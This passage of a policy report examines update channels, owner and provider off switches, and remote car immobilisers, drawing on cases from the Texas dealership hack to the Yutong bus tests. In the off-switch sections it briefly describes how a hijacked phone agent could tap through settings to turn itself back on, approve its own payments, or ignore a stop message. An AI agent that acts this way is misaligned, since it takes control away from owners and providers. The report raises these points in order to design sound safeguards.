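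Staged release limits the number of devices that a bad update reaches. If KARR's maker could send its update automatically, it might start with 1% of the cars, or 22,000, and wait two days before continuing. A fault that disabled the alarms would then affect 22,000 cars instead of 2.2 million. The other owners would wait two days longer for the repair, which is little compared with 545 days. But a staged release catches only faults that show up quickly, so malicious software that stays inactive for a month would pass every stage.

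Rollback lets a device return to the previous version of its software. When an over-the-air update fails in a car, UN Regulation 156 allows the car either to roll back or to enter a safe state. Rollback can't help a device that no longer starts. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the crashed computers by hand. Rollback can also bring back the flaw the update was meant to fix, so the device should refuse versions with known serious flaws.

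Telling the owner about each update helps with accountability, since a fleet manager may notice one that the maker never announced. But it is a weak safeguard, because most owners can't judge an update and an attacker could write a convincing notice.

These defences reduce the risk but don't remove it, so whether to have an automatic update channel depends on the device. A KARR unit has a short-range radio and a handful of functions. Giving it an internet link for updates would expose it to attack from anywhere rather than from five yards away, so removing unwanted units would be better. An AI agent that relies on its provider's servers can already be reached remotely. Blocking its automatic updates would leave known flaws in place and do little to reduce the danger, since anyone who controlled the servers could probably misuse the agent anyway.

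For agents, limiting what each update channel can change is more useful. The provider should be able to update its agent but not give it new permissions. Those should require the phone maker's separate signature and the owner's consent. An intruder at ByteDance, for example, could then misuse the assistant's existing permissions but couldn't add to them.

### Terms for the rule

The deadline should run from the day a company receives a credible report. Ninety days is a reasonable default, since many security researchers give companies that long before publishing, and Google fixed the Gemini flaw in just under that time. Equipment that a maker can't update remotely may need longer, but the company should have to apply for an extension and give its reasons. Any temporary protection that needs nothing from the owner, such as Sprint's block, should come within days. Sellers should stop supplying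 unrepaired units as soon as the flaw is confirmed.

For cars, the support period could be 15 years, which is how long US manufacturers must repair recalled vehicles for free. Seven years is realistic for phones, because Google and Samsung already promise that much on some models. When support ends, the agent should lose its system privileges unless the owner is clearly warned and chooses to keep them.

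Finally, the company should have to publish what percentage of devices have received each serious repair. If KARR's maker had been required to do this, the public would now know whether the figure was closer to 10% or 90%. If fewer than 90% of devices have the repair after a year, the company should have to pay for other ways of reaching owners and offer to remove the equipment for free.

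## Setting an off-switch requirement

Owners of KARR alarms waited 545 days for an update. During that time, a switch to turn off the alarm's radio would have protected anyone who knew about the flaw. Buyers of agent phones need a similar switch so they can turn off the agent while waiting for a repair, or if they change their minds about using it. A rule must specify an off switch that the owner controls, because "kill switch" can also mean a provider's ability to stop the agent or a remote immobiliser.

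### The owner's off switch

The person using the device controls this switch. They can use it to stop the agent if it is hijacked, makes a mistake or receives an update the owner dislikes, even if the provider is slow to act or has gone out of business.

An off-switch can fail by turning off less than the owner thinks. ZTE and ByteDance haven't disclosed whether turning off the assistant on the Nubia M153 also stops it from receiving commands. The Gemini demonstration left behind a task that ran every evening, and closing the assistant without cancelling its scheduled tasks wouldn't have stopped it.

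An agent with Android's INJECT_EVENTS permission can tap the screen as if it were the owner, so a hijacked agent could open the settings and turn itself back on. The off switch therefore has to be one the agent can't operate, such as a physical button or a system screen that accepts only real touches. Confirmation prompts need the same protection, or the agent could approve its own payments.

Once the agent is off, the phone should do everything else it did before. The agent should lose its powers and server connection, as if the owner had refused it at setup, and drop its scheduled tasks. It should stay off after a restart or an update, and security fixes should still arrive through the phone's ordinary system updates. Deleting the agent's stored data should be a separate choice, because an owner who suspects a hijacking may first want to see what the agent remembered.

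### When the driver isn't the account holder

Whoever holds the account for a car can control its remote functions, and that person may be an abusive former partner. California's Senate Bill 1394, signed in 2024, lets a survivor of abuse ask the carmaker to cut off another person's remote access to the car. The carmaker must do so within two business days, even if the survivor isn't the account holder. The survivor must show proof of a right to the car, such as the title or a court order.

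Two business days is a long time to wait for someone whose former partner can see where the car is. Cars built from 2028 must therefore also have an interior control that lets the driver cut off location access immediately. The law applies to carmakers and companies acting for them, so it probably doesn't cover a dealer-installed alarm.

The same control also lets a thief switch off the tracking from the driver's seat. One imperfect compromise is for the control to cut off the account holder at once but leave a tracking channel that works only after a police report. An abuser could still file a false report to find a survivor, so the police would have to check who is driving before passing on a location.

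The person who set up a household's speaker, locks and assistant may have moved out and still have the password. Anyone who lives with a device should be able to stop its agent locally, without logging in.

### The provider's stop

The company that runs the agent controls this off-switch. Unlike the owner's switch, it protects owners who never read security notices. When ByteDance withdrew its assistant from WeChat, owners didn't have to change a setting.

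The provider may be reluctant to use the off-switch because halting a popular agent would lose it money and customers. A stop can also fail if it is only a message that the agent's own software reads, because altered software could ignore it. The phone's operating system should therefore carry out the stop. The stop should be able to halt only the agent, so that if an intruder sends a false one, phone owners lose just some convenience until the provider restores the service.

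Switching off an agent halfway through a task can itself cause harm. If the agent has paid for a flight but not yet booked the hotel, it should take no further steps and leave the owner a list of what it did and didn't finish.

A rule also has to specify what the agent does when it can't reach the provider. If it keeps running, an attacker who blocks the connection can keep a flawed agent in operation. If it stops, a fault at the provider stops every agent at once. For a phone agent, stopping is the better choice, because the phone still makes calls and opens apps. Stopping is a worse choice for a system that controls a car's ignition, because the car may not start, as owners in Russia and the United States have found.

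Legislators have mostly considered how to stop AI systems in general, and none of the measures below gives someone who buys an agent phone today a right to an off switch. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to let the people overseeing them halt them safely with a "stop" button or similar procedure. That duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone it to December 2027 at the earliest, and an assistant that shops and books taxis would mostly fall outside the high-risk categories. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it. China's Implementation Opinions of May 2026 give the user the final say over an agent's decisions. That implies some way to stop the agent, but the Opinions are policy guidance and don't specify a control.

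### What phone locks did to theft

A remote immobiliser makes the whole device useless, and the best-known evidence that this can do some good comes from phones. California's Senate Bill 962, signed in August 2014, requires that owners of smartphones made from July 2015 and sold in the state be able to lock a stolen phone remotely so that nobody else can use it. According to FindLaw, the function must be on by default, and a retailer who knowingly sells a phone that doesn't comply faces a penalty of $500 to $2,500. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) notes that the buyer may turn the function off.

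Phone thefts in the United States fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014, according to PhoneArena's *As new kill-switch bill becomes law in California* (2015). ABC7 News' *Smartphone theft down in San Francisco thanks to recent state law* (2017) reports that smartphone robberies in the city were 22% lower in 2016 than in 2015 and 50% lower than in 2013, and that officials credited California's kill-switch law.

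The dates don't fit that explanation very well. The national fall came before the law applied to any phones. In San Francisco, the two percentages imply that robberies were about 36% below their 2013 level in 2015 and about 50% below it in 2016. Most of that drop had happened by the end of 2015, when the law had covered only phones made in the previous six months.

Apple had offered its own lock since September 2013, which may explain some of the early fall. The Wall Street Journal compared iPhone thefts in four cities before and after that date. According to RCR Wireless News' *Does the kill switch work?*, thefts fell in San Francisco, Oakland and Austin, but Seattle didn't follow the pattern. Apple's lock reached all four cities at the same time, so something local, such as policing, must account for part of the difference.

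Nobody can compare California with states without kill-switch phones, because the big makers adopted California's requirements nationwide. Tom's Guide's *California Kill-Switch Law Based on Garbage Research* (2014) accepted the idea in theory but attacked the research behind the bill. Locks probably deter thieves, but nobody has shown how much the law added to what Apple was already doing.

Attackers have also abused phone locks. In May 2014, strangers used stolen Apple passwords to lock iPhones in Australia and demanded money to unlock them. Each password gave access to only one person's devices, which limited the damage.

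### Key chips and trackers

For cars, the evidence is better, but most of it concerns devices that can't stop a car from a distance.

In December 2025 a group of US states settled with Hyundai and Kia over millions of cars that lacked an engine immobiliser, a standard anti-theft device that lets the engine start only if it recognises a chip in the key. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *States reach settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025), the omission caused an epidemic of thefts. No company or stranger can trigger an immobiliser over a network. The EU required immobilisers in new cars from 1998, and the economists Jan van Ours and Ben Vollaard estimated that the rule cut car theft in the Netherlands by about half, even after accounting for thieves who switched to older cars.

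Trackers also help. In 1998 Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in American cities where LoJack, a hidden transmitter that police use to find stolen cars, became available. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, so most of the benefit went to people who hadn't bought it. Marco Gonzalez-Navarro later studied Mexico, where Ford fitted LoJack to certain new models in some states. He found that the theft risk for those cars fell by 48%, though some thefts moved to neighbouring states.

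Both studies concern an older radio system. Companies that sell modern telematics advertise fast recoveries without comparing their customers' cars with similar cars that have no tracker.

Remote control does add some protection in a few cases. General Motors' OnStar service has been able to slow a stolen car at the request of police since 2009, which can end a chase before anyone gets hurt. But a regulator should credit a remote immobiliser only with the thefts that a key chip and a tracker would have missed.

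### A former employee and a lender

Lenders who sell cars to people with poor credit often fit a starter-interrupt device, which lets them remotely keep the car from starting if the borrower falls behind on payments. Texas Auto Center, a dealership in Austin, used these devices in 2010. *Texan accused of disabling 100 cars over Internet* (Carlton, 2010) reported that a former employee used a colleague's password to disable more than 100 customers' cars and set off their horns. People missed work and had to pay for tow trucks.

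The dealership had closed the man's own account when it let him go. According to a Wired report quoted in Schneier's *Disabling Cars by Remote Control* (2010), he first looked up particular customers, then found a database of all 1,100 people whose cars had the device and began going through it in alphabetical order. The dealership at first thought the complaints were due to mechanical trouble. The problem ended only when the dealership reset its passwords, according to The Register's *Ex-worker blamed for car immobilisation hack* (2010). These reports date from around the arrest, so they give the police's account and not a verdict, though the stranded cars aren't in dispute.

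The next case involved no intruder. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that polices lenders, sued the loan company USASF Servicing in August 2023. CFPB (2023) alleged that the company wrongly disabled cars at least 7,500 times, including at least 1,500 times after promising the customer it wouldn't. It also alleged that the company set off warning tones more than 71,000 times when borrowers weren't in default or were already discussing their payments.

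USASF filed for bankruptcy and never answered the complaint, so the court found it liable by default and the allegations were never tested at trial. CFPB's *USASF Servicing, LLC* records a $10 million penalty and about $32.6 million in relief for consumers, which the bankrupt company may not be able to pay.

When it calculated damages in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. USASF Servicing, LLC* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia accepted an expert's estimate that a wrongly disabled car costs its driver about $500. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights, Issue 28, Fall 2022* (2022) had already listed devices that interfered with driving among the unfair or deceptive practices the agency's examiners found at other car-loan companies.

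### Cars that waited for a signal

In late November 2025, hundreds of Porsches in Russia stopped working. Owners reported that their engines shut down or wouldn't start, according to The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025). The cars had a factory-fitted satellite alarm, the Vehicle Tracking System. Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, said the cars had lost contact with it. The Independent's *Hundreds of cars suddenly stop working across Russia* explains that the system immobilises the engine if it loses the satellite link.

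The cause of the lost link is unknown. Rolf suggested that somebody might have cut it deliberately but offered no evidence. According to heise online's *Porsche in Russia*, Porsche, which stopped delivering cars to Russia in 2022, said that it wasn't responsible for the system, a country-specific version, and that no other market was affected. Some owners got their cars running again by disconnecting the battery.

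An ordinary fault, rather than sabotage, is a plausible reason the cars in Russia wouldn't start. Years earlier, Porsche had sent US workshops a bulletin about cars from model years 2010 to 2018 with a retrofitted version of its tracking system. Some wouldn't start because the alarm's control unit had trouble communicating with the rest of the car. The bulletin doesn't establish what happened in Russia.

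Intoxalock makes breathalyser locks for cars, which American courts and licensing authorities require for some people caught driving drunk. The locks need regular recalibration at a service centre, every 25 to 30 days for some drivers in Connecticut. After a cyberattack on 14 March 2026, the company paused some of its systems as a precaution and couldn't do the calibrations, so some cars that were overdue wouldn't start. Semafor's *Breathalyzer cyberattack blocks US drivers* (2026) puts the number of people unable to drive in the thousands. In Connecticut, Intoxalock had about 6,000 customers and estimated that 7–10%, or 420 to 600 people, had needed a calibration, according to CT Mirror (2026).

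The locks stopped cars from starting because their calibrations were overdue. None of the reports describes an attacker sending a command to a car. On 18 March Intoxalock set up a ten-day extension for affected customers, and by 22 March the company was running normally again. A lock that allowed ten extra days automatically would therefore have prevented most of the lockouts. It would also have given a few drunk drivers ten extra days without a calibration, though the breath test would still have worked.

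### The Norwegian bus tests

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for the Oslo area, tested a new electric bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong could reach its bus's control system for the battery and power supply over the mobile network, through a Romanian SIM card, and so could "in theory" stop the bus. The VDL bus couldn't receive over-the-air updates, so its maker couldn't reach it this way. The buses' cameras weren't connected to the internet.

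Yutong called remote control technically impossible. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said that it updates buses only with the operator's approval and that the updates cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions. Yutong's account conflicts with Ruter's on whether Yutong has a path to the power system. Ruter's finding deserves more weight on that point because Ruter examined a bus. But Ruter showed only that a path existed, and nobody has reported Yutong using it to stop a bus.

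British investigators similarly concluded in January 2026 that disabling the buses remotely was technically possible but that there was no evidence of sabotage, according to RSIS (2026). In May the transport secretary told Parliament that workshops, not remote connections, install updates on the roughly 600 Yutong buses in England, according to Beyond the Vote's summary, *Letter from the Secretary of State for Transport relating to connected buses* (2026). This current practice doesn't remove the capability the investigators found. In Denmark, which had 262 Yutong buses, a review found no documented cybersecurity gap specific to Chinese buses, according to EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* (2026), a brief report from a minor outlet. That is compatible with the Norwegian result, because any maker with the same access could do the same thing.

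The Yutong bus's critical functions have only one connection to the outside world, so they are easy to cut off. Ruter is installing a firewall at that connection and can delay incoming signals to inspect an update before the bus receives it. This in effect gives Ruter its own off switch. A purchasing contract could require that every vehicle have a single connection point like this and that the buyer control it.

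### The impaired-driving mandate

In 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to require new passenger cars to have technology that detects an impaired driver and prevents or limits driving. The technology must work passively, unlike Intoxalock's device, which the driver has to blow into. NHTSA missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule.

Opponents call this a government kill switch. In January 2026 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment by Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, to deny it funding. Equipment inside the car would trigger the function, and the law doesn't give police or anyone else a way to stop a car remotely. But it doesn't forbid a carmaker from connecting that equipment to its servers either, and after the Spireon case that is a reasonable worry. NHTSA could settle much of the argument by requiring that no outside command can trigger the function.

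Errors are the bigger problem. If a million cars each start three times a day and the system wrongly stops a sober driver once in every 10,000 starts, it would stop 300 sober drivers a day, or about 110,000 a year. Drunk driving killed about 12,400 people in the United States in 2023, or roughly 43 for every million vehicles on the road. Saving even a few of those 43 lives might justify a lot of annoyance, if wrongly stopped drivers could get going again within minutes.

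The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving reports in *In-Car Breathalyzers Prevented 5.7 Million Drunk Driving Attempts Since 2006* (2026) that breathalyser locks have blocked 5.7 million start attempts by drunk drivers over two decades. Nobody knows how many of those trips would have ended in a crash. Most of the drivers had a record of drunk driving, so a blocked start was much more likely to be correct than it would be among all drivers.

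### One million cars and one stolen login

Suppose one company can immobilise a million cars remotely. Thieves take about three in every thousand American cars a year, so this fleet would lose about 3,000. Assume the immobiliser prevents a tenth of those thefts, beyond what key chips and trackers already prevent, and each theft costs $10,000. Preventing 300 thefts would then save $3 million a year.

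Let *p* be the chance in any year that someone uses one stolen login to disable the whole fleet. At the court's figure of $500 for each wrongly disabled car, that attack would cost $500 million, so the expected loss is *p* × $500 million a year. The expected loss equals the benefit when *p* is 0.6%, or about one attack every 167 years.

| Assumptions | Thefts prevented, value per year | Expected loss per year | Result |
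|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 0.1%, a tenth of thefts prevented | $3 million | $0.5 million | Gain of $2.5 million |
| *p* = 1%, a tenth of thefts prevented | $3 million | $5 million | Loss of $2 million |
| *p* = 1%, three tenths of thefts prevented | $9 million | $5 million | Gain of $4 million |
| *p* = 5%, three tenths of thefts prevented | $9 million | $25 million | Loss of $16 million |

The result depends mostly on *p*. The share of thefts prevented might be wrong by a factor of three or so, but nobody knows *p* to within a factor of a hundred. It is above zero, because the Texas login reached every car on the dealer's list and researchers got into Spireon's control panel. The $500 is also probably too low for a mass shutdown, because it comes from drivers stranded one at a time. If a million cars stopped on the same morning, there wouldn't be nearly enough tow trucks, and some of the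 cars would belong to nurses and ambulance crews. At $1,000 a car, the break-even chance drops to 0.3%.

A designer doesn't have to know *p*, though. Three thousand thefts a year is about eight a day, so a system that refused to immobilise more than 20 cars a day without a second person's approval could still handle almost every genuine request. An intruder who went unnoticed for 30 days could disable 600 cars, at a cost of $300,000. Even with *p* at 1%, the expected loss would be $3,000 a year. The stolen login must not be able to change the limit, so the limit can't be a setting on the same control panel.

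The limit wouldn't stop a company from slowly misusing its own immobilisers. At $500 each, USASF's 7,500 wrongful disablings come to about $3.75 million. That is more than the year's benefit in the example, although the disablings may have been spread over more than a year.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it protects against | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical switch for the agent or its radio | Remote attacks, and an agent that turns itself back on | Owners who don't know the equipment is there, and thieves who find the switch |
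| Button press inside the car before a new phone can connect | A stranger standing outside, as with KARR | A stolen login on the company's server, or someone who has already been in the car |
| Stop that halts the agent and leaves the device working | Hijacked or faulty agents. A false stop does little harm | Whatever the agent did before the stop |
| No immobilising while in use | A car that loses power on the road | Cars stranded at home or at work |

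The UC San Diego researchers propose a check that uses a button inside the car. They show a KARR button already fitted at the bottom of the dashboard, so the check may be cheap, and the maker might be able to add it with software alone. The same idea applies to phones and household agents, which should require a touch on the device itself before accepting a new controller.

A physical switch is the most trustworthy control because software cannot operate it. Many smart speakers already have a button that turns off the microphones. Phone makers are unlikely to give up space for a button that most people would rarely use, and a protected system screen would work nearly as well. A switch under the dashboard for a dealer-installed alarm would be useful only if the owner learned about it from a label or the handover papers.

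A ban on immobilising vehicles in use should allow immobilisation only after the driver has parked and switched off the engine, as KARR's unit already requires. Zero speed is not enough, because a car may be stopped at a red light or on a level crossing. A bus should be able to finish its route and let people off before it is immobilised.

A regulator should require that both the owner and the provider can turn off an AI agent, and that doing so leaves the rest of the device working. Neither theft prevention nor safety justifies letting a company disable someone's phone because the assistant on it has a flaw. Owners can keep an anti-theft lock tied to their own account.

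Cars should not have remote immobilisers unless the buyer asks for one or a loan contract clearly provides for it. If the immobiliser is there because of a loan, the lender should have to remove or permanently disable it when the borrower pays off the loan. While it is active, each command should include the name of the employee who sent it, and the driver should get a warning before the car is disabled and a way to start it in an emergency. The car should still start if the immobiliser loses contact with its server.
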